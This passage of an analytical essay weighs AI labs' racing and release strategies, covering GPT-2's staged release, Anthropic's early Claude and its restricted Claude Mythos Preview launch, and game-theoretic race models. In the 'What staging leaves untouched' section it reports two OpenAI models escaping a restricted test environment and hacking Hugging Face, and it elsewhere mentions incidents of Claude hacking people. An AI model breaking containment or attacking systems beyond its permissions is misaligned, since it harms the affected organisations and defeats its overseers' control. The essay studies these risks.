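Mowshowitz accepts that the nine choices involved substantial sacrifices and sees no nefarious schemes behind them. He also thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic's decisions in several cases, sometimes in ways the public can't see. Larch's missing chips raised the same problem. The Pentagon dispute is probably the clearest of the nine cases, because Anthropic named its conditions before it lost the contract and outsiders know roughly what the contract was worth.

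Calvin's very different list began with Anthropic's team designing its own chips, its $500 billion in compute deals, the 26% of its AI development tasks that Claude now leads, and the compute it spends on speeding up AI research. He also criticised the looser safety policy, a separate and weaker compliance framework, a letter to Congress that blamed incidents in which Claude hacked people on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked bill. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business from before his call to slow down, and that the two policy changes gave the company flexibility it needed. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better.

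The two lists barely overlap. Amodei's nine choices concern who may use the models, what the company publishes and what it supports in politics. None is a decision to train a less capable model or to delay training, though he announced a delay to the next model the following month. Calvin's first four complaints are all about how fast Anthropic builds. Anthropic may therefore have made real sacrifices over releases and customers while continuing training and research as fast as any competitor.

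### Does leading speed everyone up?

Mowshowitz makes the main objection to the whole strategy. He says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its rivals then join both races. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the standards at the "top" are. He thinks Anthropic's own standards are still badly inadequate, so rivals who copy them gain too little safety to make up for the extra speed. He also points to the admission in Amodei's footnote, arguing that if a lab can spread good practices from second place, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward to do so.

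The case for selling products depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and people disagree about that. *Core views* described three possibilities: existing methods might nearly suffice, safety might take a large scientific effort, or it might be essentially impossible, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic's strategy makes most sense in the second case, where a careful lab's methods can work and other labs can adopt them. If safety is essentially impossible, spreading good practices helps little, and every month by which AI development speeds up does harm. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it should act as though it might be in that last case until it had enough evidence otherwise.

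Critics who say Anthropic's founders accelerated AI development start with their work before the company existed. *Core views* says that in 2019 several future members of the founding team developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computation, and that the team went on to lead the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. They published both results, and critics say this showed every competitor what to do. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that it would have a lead, and this reasoning is recognisably the same as Anthropic's today.

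A common defence is that somebody else would soon have done it anyway. Hao's account makes this less certain, because Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool their computing for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. But the same account suggests that ChatGPT did more than GPT-3 to set off the rush, and OpenAI released ChatGPT after Anthropic's founders had left. Anthropic had chosen to use the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Even so, this may not have prevented acceleration, if the false rumour of an Anthropic launch led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner.

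Anthropic once treated being ahead as a reason to hold back, but now treats it as a source of influence. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Amodei telling a podcast that labs shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 and claimed that it beat GPT-4, readers of LessWrong were confused. Anthropic could defend the change by saying that rivals were by then racing whatever it did, but that defence needs an argument about what would happen if it stopped.

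Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because other actors, possibly including authoritarian states, would continue and the world would lose AI's benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) gives a more detailed reply to people who think a safety-minded company must stop alone and raise the alarm. He would prefer a global pause. If governments fail to arrange one, he wants the companies that care about alignment to be as far ahead as possible. Alignment means that an AI pursues what people intend. Just before superintelligence, these companies could stop together and "burn the lead", spending the months they are ahead on alignment research with help from very advanced AI. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but says he finds it hard to think of a better one for a world where the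 race continues.

The plan works only if Anthropic has a long enough lead to use for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Suppose that competition from Anthropic brings superintelligence forward by a year, but the company reaches the last stage one month ahead. Everybody loses twelve months of safety research on weaker models, and Anthropic gains one month of research on much stronger ones. This is worthwhile only if that one month is worth more than the twelve. It might be, if the most serious problems appear only in the strongest models and those models do most of the research. No one knows how much Anthropic has accelerated the field, and the tradeoff would look better if the figure were less than a year. But the company would also have to stop when its technology was most valuable, and it has already withdrawn its earlier commitment to pause.

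In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) leaves open whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. He argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. The case for Anthropic's strategy therefore depends partly on its lobbying. The draft bill it circulated in autumn 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law. But by the end of November, Amodei was asking for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, and for federal rules that Mowshowitz welcomed because they would leave states free to go further in most areas.

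## The case for releasing in steps, and what the trials showed

Anthropic defends its products mainly by arguing that they give it influence over rivals and governments. OpenAI gives a simpler reason for releasing models: people learn how to make AI safe by using it. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases each generation widely so that developers and society can learn from it before the next one arrives.

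Labs have also tried more cautious ways of releasing models. In a staged release, a lab releases a model in steps, by size, feature or group of users, and checks the effects between steps. In a restricted release, only selected users get the model. The best-known trials are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's first Claude in 2022 and its Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In each case, the value of waiting depended on what the lab did with the time and how soon someone else released something similar.

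### What OpenAI expects to learn from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, describes a change in the company's view of AI progress. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, a lab could learn little from today's systems about the one that matters, and could only rehearse by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, labs make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

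The company expects releasing in steps to have two benefits. Real users do things that testers don't think of, which reveals failures that tests miss. Society also gets time to adapt, because people meet weaker systems before stronger ones. Even Sutskever, whose company sells nothing, expects to release its AI gradually.

Both benefits depend on the steps being small. If a new model is far better than the last one at something dangerous, experience with the last one is a poor guide, and the public has had no practice dealing with the danger. OpenAI allows for this, writing that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, and that it might then limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed while keeping the AI itself private. OpenAI's stated strategy therefore includes restricted release, but as an exception.

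Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Evidence that strong will usually come from people misusing the model after its release, when it is too late to inform the decision to release it.

The claim that use reveals hidden failures does have good support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before it restored limited access. OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment. But the failures were found through internal use,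 so the episode doesn't show that a lab needs a public release to find them.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version and withheld the training data and code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam.

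The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so the plan to release every size in turn seems to have come later. It adopted the term "staged release" in a May update, when it also began sharing the larger versions with selected partners. By November it had released all four sizes.

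| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility score of its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not surveyed |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from one of the partners. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain gave each model the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and the model wrote the rest. They collected 300 stories from each model, and 200 people per model each read one and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Many readers could not follow the logic, and one noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author was not human.

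*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported these results alongside OpenAI's own research. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave the small increase as a reason to release the largest. That reasoning is sensible up to a point, but the small increase also means that the August release had already made available most of the ability to write convincing fake news. Staged release can go wrong in this way, because a lab that compares each model only with the last one it released could end up releasing a dangerous model even if no single step looked dangerous.

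The research on detecting model-written text was less reassuring. Given an even mix of human and model-written texts, a simple detector classified 88% correctly for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI had written in August that a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy to be useful in practice.

To see why 95% accuracy is too low, suppose GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a website's million posts. A detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

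OpenAI also looked for misuse by watching websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but no working code or campaign. They attributed the discussion to the publicity around the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. They could not monitor governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

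Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that misuse was at least possible. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models wrote propaganda mostly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed much more of this text than of ordinary GPT-2 output.

The lack of visible misuse might mean that holding back the largest model worked, or that GPT-2 was not much use to propagandists. The second seems more likely. The 774-million-parameter model was public for about three months and wrote stories almost as credible as the largest model's, yet OpenAI saw no campaign that used it.

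### How long OpenAI stayed ahead

By August 2019 more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, but none had yet released a model as large as OpenAI's. Two master's students at Brown University released one later that month.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had never worked on language models before. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built, and used computing from Google that they valued at about $50,000. They said that slower methods would cost much less. They argued that delaying a release makes sense only if the model is hard to copy, and that this one wasn't. They also thought that a public model would help people build better detectors.

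OpenAI had withheld its largest model for about six months when an outside group released an equivalent, and it then waited almost three months more. When it released the model in November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger ones since August. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

Those last months offered very little protection, but OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

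Several groups followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute released Grover in stages, and the companies Hugging Face and AI21 also held back larger models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. This is some evidence for Anthropic's later claim that careful practices spread. But a single capable group that disagreed could still have released a similar model, and OpenAI could not easily tell how close such a group was. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going, and recommended that labs talk to one another more before they publish.

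Because OpenAI withheld the training data, the Brown students had to build their own copy, OpenWebText, which they published. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), it became the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face's site, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023. Facebook had also used it to develop its language model RoBERTa. OpenAI then built its better GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa, so the detector drew on a copy of the data OpenAI had withheld.

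In 2025 OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power because it had expected AGI to arrive in one jump. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that GPT-2 had deserved caution at the time and that releasing it gradually was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He seems to be right about the consistency, since OpenAI released a small model, studied how people used it and then released a larger one, which is what it now recommends. It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. The harm that OpenAI feared did not appear in 2019, but nobody could have known that in February.

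### The options between closed and open

People could download every version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released, so OpenAI could choose when to publish a model but not take it back afterwards. Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, later moved to Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a wider range of choices, with six levels of access.

| Level of access | What people outside the lab get | Example at launch |
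|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no news that the system exists | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with the option to adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | A copy that they can run and change | Meta's OPT-175B |
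| Fully open | A copy, the training data and the other components | BLOOM, by an international research group |

Openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for the developer to control misuse. For each level of access, a lab can also choose whether to admit everyone or only people it has approved. Restricting downloads to approved people works badly, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

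*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers keep the model and let people use it without giving them direct access. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from modifying or reverse engineering it to get around the restrictions. Cloud services suit this best because the model stays on the developer's computers.

Structured access makes an early release less risky. A lab that finds a new kind of misuse can add a filter or close an account the same day, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2. But the lab can't undo harm that has already happened, so this method is weakest where a single misuse could be catastrophic.

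Keeping a model's weights private is also very good for business, since a lab can charge for every request to a model that nobody else has. The decision to do so is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a lab puts safety first. Solaiman found that developers had generally restricted access more since GPT-2, and that large companies' most powerful models tended to be closed. Safety may explain part of this, but the companies had commercial reasons too. She also warns that closed release concentrates power, because the few companies that can build these systems also decide who may use them and for what.

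### The Claude that Anthropic kept for research

The first Claude began at the closed end of this range, because Anthropic kept it for safety research before selling it. In *Core views*, the company wrote that it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and wanted to be careful about demonstrating what frontier models could do, even if it didn't publish its methods. Anthropic worried about encouraging other developers to go faster, whereas OpenAI had mainly worried about what people would do with GPT-2.

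Anthropic had kept its chatbot private for roughly half a year when the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 removed most of this reason for doing so. Once millions of people could talk to a capable chatbot, withholding another one no longer kept the idea secret. By March 2023, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude.

Anthropic used the delay for safety research, but that only partly explains why it kept Claude private. Researchers can keep studying a model after its release, and may learn more from how people use it. Waiting helped the research mainly because the young company did not yet have to run a product. The case for waiting therefore depended on the hope of slowing the AI race, and that hope ended when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

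The wait probably put Anthropic at a large disadvantage. OpenAI got the first mass audience for a chatbot, which brought it publicity, revenue and a lot of information about what users wanted. Nobody can reliably estimate how much Anthropic lost, because the 2022 Claude might or might not have become as popular as ChatGPT.

Of the three trials, this may be the one in which the lab gave up the most. But Anthropic explained the decision in *Core views* after ChatGPT's success had made it look like a sacrifice. When a company announces that it is holding a model back, it also gives its rivals some reason to think they have time. Without such an announcement, Anthropic's rivals had to guess, and according to Mallaby's book, OpenAI guessed wrong and hurried.

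### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried a restricted release on a much larger scale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; Apple; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) called the restricted launch a departure from how companies had previously released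 proprietary frontier models.

Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and some might not be careful, so it wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible first. It had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that would let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The developers of both programs had fixed these two flaws by the time of the announcement.

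Anthropic made better use of the delay before wider release than OpenAI did with GPT-2, because a repaired flaw stays repaired even after rivals catch up. OpenAI's partners studied what might go wrong, and much of what they learned concerned a model that others soon surpassed. By early June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and it was inviting about 150 more organisations. But finding a flaw helps only when somebody fixes it and users install the fix, so the number found overstates the improvement in safety.

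Anthropic paid for part of this, offering up to $100 million in usage credits and giving $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. So the restricted release was also a product launch for a small group of wealthy customers. Anthropic still gave up sales to everyone else, unless it lacked the chips to serve them, as Larch did in the invented example.

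### Was Mythos dangerous enough to justify the wait?

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected that Anthropic's claims were overhyped and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model for themselves. This is a drawback of restricted release, since the lab that benefits from a dramatic claim also controls access to most of the evidence.

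*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and distinguished two skills, both of which an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) and turning a known weakness into a working attack (exploit development).

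Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had caused no catastrophe. However, some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, and other tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

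The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The security company AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools at finding problems.

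Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at telling which flaws were serious. This helps defenders, who have to check every report, but it complicates the case for Glasswing. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building attacks, which is a good reason to keep it away from attackers. Its advance in finding flaws, which defenders needed most, was less certain. Some of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have come from its budget, which Anthropic could have spent on a similar search with an older, publicly available model.

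### How the restriction ended

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. According to mythos.one, a website about these models, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners could instead use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards in some areas. The site's *How to Use Claude Mythos* says Anthropic describes the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards.

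This is close to what Shevlane proposed. Anthropic keeps the model on computers it controls or rents, and sets different limits for each group of users. In April it planned to apply iterative deployment to its new safeguards, by trying them first on an Opus model that posed less risk and improving them there. In October it added three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work and have fewer requests blocked.

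Rivals had not clearly caught up by June. If Epoch's trend had continued, other developers would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, seven months after its announcement, though the uncertainty range runs from July 2026 to May 2027. A rival already ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was, might need less time. Both earlier intervals lost most of their purpose when someone else released a similar system, but Anthropic ended this one itself, apparently because it thought its safeguards were ready.

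That is how a restricted release ought to end, but safety then depends entirely on the safeguards. Defenders had had access for only about two months, though some partners had started a few weeks earlier. Large organisations can be slow to install fixes, and attackers can learn from each published fix where the flaw was. A model that is unusually good at building attacks makes that delay more dangerous. Attackers gain little from the launch if Fable 5's filters work, but two months was probably too short if people can reliably get round them.

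*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls Glasswing a differential access programme that limits the model to a few major technology companies. Their software runs on a very large share of the world's computers, so the selection makes sense for security. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and a smaller competitor could reasonably object that Anthropic gave its best model to the industry's strongest firms first. The concentration of power that Solaiman warned about is hard to avoid in any restricted release. A lab could reduce the problem by letting someone else choose the partners, and Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

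### What staging leaves untouched

All these methods control who outside the lab can use a model. Labs apply them after training the model, and often after staff have been using it for some time. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search real software for weeks before the public knew the model existed.

A model can also do harm before anyone outside the lab has access to it. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Releasing smaller versions first or limiting access to trusted customers would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. The useful precautions would have come earlier, in how the lab contained the models and what it let them do.

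A lab can also use a withheld model to build its successor. Staged release doesn't slow this, and even the pause on general releases that Anthropic announced in late 2026 allowed smaller-scale research to continue. Using a model for research while withholding it may widen the gap between what the lab has and what the public has seen. That would undermine OpenAI's argument for gradual release, because people can't adapt to systems they don't know about, and the next model released would be a bigger jump from the last one they saw.

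## The case that competition overrides founders' intentions

A lab can release its models in careful steps and still train the next one as fast as possible. Sceptics think competition pushes every lab to train that fast, even if its founders intended not to. They can accept that the founders were sincere, because they expect sincere people in a race to take much the same risks as anyone else.

### Bengio's appeal to people inside the labs

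Yoshua Bengio made this case to the labs' own staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He begins with his own mistake of telling himself for years that catastrophic risks from AI were remote and that somebody would fix them in time, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. He asks people at the frontier labs to reflect just as honestly on what they are part of.

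Bengio accepts that the chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, the profit motive and the race itself. He writes that each American company believes it must get to self-improving AI before the others because only it would use the technology morally. He rejects this because he thinks that no company, and neither the United States nor China, is prepared to build AI safely. He had also complained, in his September speech to the UN Security Council, that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, likewise argues that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm.

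The letter is also a recruiting appeal for LawZero, so Bengio has a stake in its conclusion. He concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public, and that this is a real reason to stay. The letter is much clearer about where the race leads than about how it changes a particular lab's decisions.

### Did each safety-first lab add another racer?

OpenAI's founders did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to control human-level AI alone. Anthropic's founders, and later Sutskever, left OpenAI to start new labs. Each group thought it could do better than the existing labs. A sceptic would say that the result was four labs instead of one, each giving the others a reason to hurry.

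Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* how good intentions can lead to racing. People who believe their lab will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to give up a safety principle that would slow it down. In Zarkesh's account, this is how Anthropic went from being reluctant at first to speed up the field to seeing faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

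Zarkesh also sees an incentive for Anthropic to keep thinking badly of its competitors. Much of Anthropic's case for speed is that nobody else can be trusted to lead, so thinking better of OpenAI would make its own speed harder to justify. This is one former employee's judgement, and Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its safety research, its policy work and some costly recent decisions. But this incentive, unlike greed, explains why a lab full of altruists might race as hard as any other.

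Counting safety-first labs probably overstates how much they have intensified competition. Google would have built large models anyway, and Meta and several Chinese companies entered the race without any founding promise about safety. SSI has released nothing, but it could still put pressure on other labs, as Anthropic did if a false rumour about it really hurried the release of ChatGPT.

A new lab also takes people from existing ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry with a fixed pool of resources that firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed, which raises the risk of disaster if one succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The real new labs drew researchers from a limited pool, as in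 the model, but they also brought in billions of dollars of new money.

Using the same model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find an exception to the sceptics' rule: in some circumstances, a cautious public entrant makes things better. LawZero, a nonprofit with government funding, is the closest of the five labs to such an entrant.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, models the race to build AI as a simple mathematical game. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

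A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, as e is called in the paper, is the value a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two labs, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. It then gets almost s − d, its chance of building an AI that works. If it stays behind instead, it gets s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. Undercutting pays when

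s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore keep its safety at d/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety to overtake. It would therefore overtake, and the leader would have to cut its safety to get back in front. At 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 either way, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the follower lost only half as much by coming second (e = 0.25), the leader could keep its safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

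The paper gives every team the same e, but the e in this calculation is the follower's, meaning how badly the lab behind wants to win. A nonprofit charter or patient investors might make the leading lab care much less about winning. As long as the labs keep responding to each other, that does not raise the level of safety the leader can maintain while staying ahead, because that level still depends on the follower's e. SSI can insulate itself from market pressure, but OpenAI would still face it.

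If the safety-minded lab is the follower and is indifferent to losing (e = 0), it never gains by undercutting the leader on safety, so the leader can be completely safe, at least until a third lab gets close. In this model, a lab that cares about safety does most good as a close second that doesn't mind losing. Anthropic wants to lead, and if Zarkesh is right about how little it trusts its rivals, its e is high.

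A leader could also escape the formula by publicly committing to complete safety, provided its rival believes it. With d = 0.2, the follower can then win with safety just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster is about 20%, compared with 60% when both labs keep adjusting. The leader loses the race, but it prefers this outcome if its own e is below 0.5. A founding promise could therefore matter a lot in this model if it were a promise to accept losing and rivals believed it. Anthropic's commitment to pause was the closest any of these labs came to such a promise, and Anthropic has withdrawn it.

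### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum µ. A large µ means capability matters more than recklessness. The figures below use their formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2, so the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
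|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With one exception, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the top two teams in a larger field are usually closer together, which increases the danger. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each team in a larger field is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting precautions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than recklessness. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a large field rarely has a weak winner.

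Whether a new lab does harm depends on where it joins the race. In the two-lab example with e = 0.5, an entrant 0.05 behind the leader would reduce the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.1. An entrant 0.3 ahead of the old leader could keep its own safety at 0.6. Anthropic's case for leading is roughly this second scenario, and it works only if the new leader is further ahead than the old leader was.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar result from a more detailed model, in which labs choose how much compute to spend on capabilities research. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% as an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the direction of the change means much.

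Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams would be safest if they knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows its rival is close also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. With two teams and a low e and µ, making everyone's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own, but knowing nothing is never less safe than either.

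But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to what they see. A firm that can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an agreement to go slowly. This model seems closer to the present situation, because labs watch each other for years and can change their plans. The result is another reason to worry about AI models that labs use internally without telling anyone.

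*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence as well. In the experiment, people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The players had far less at stake than a lab's managers, but the pattern fits the model, where the danger comes from what the follower is willing to do.

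### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Real teams may dislike some rivals more than others, know only roughly how capable each team is, and be unsure how safe their own systems are. The model's race also has a single finish line, and every precaution slows a team down, though in practice some safety work improves the product. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who might punish a careless lab.

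Winning may also be worth less than the model assumes. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that late entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that some studies find this often outweighs the advantage of being first. They also think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final prize. Most of these omissions make the model too pessimistic, but one makes it too optimistic. Teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, while a real lab could easily believe its safety was 0.8 when it was 0.4.

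### When cooperation is rational

Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, treat careless racing as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. They ask what would make it rational for a profit-seeking company to be careful anyway. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful when

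pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Here the company gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it is careless, and d if both are careless. This d is unrelated to the lead d in the race model.

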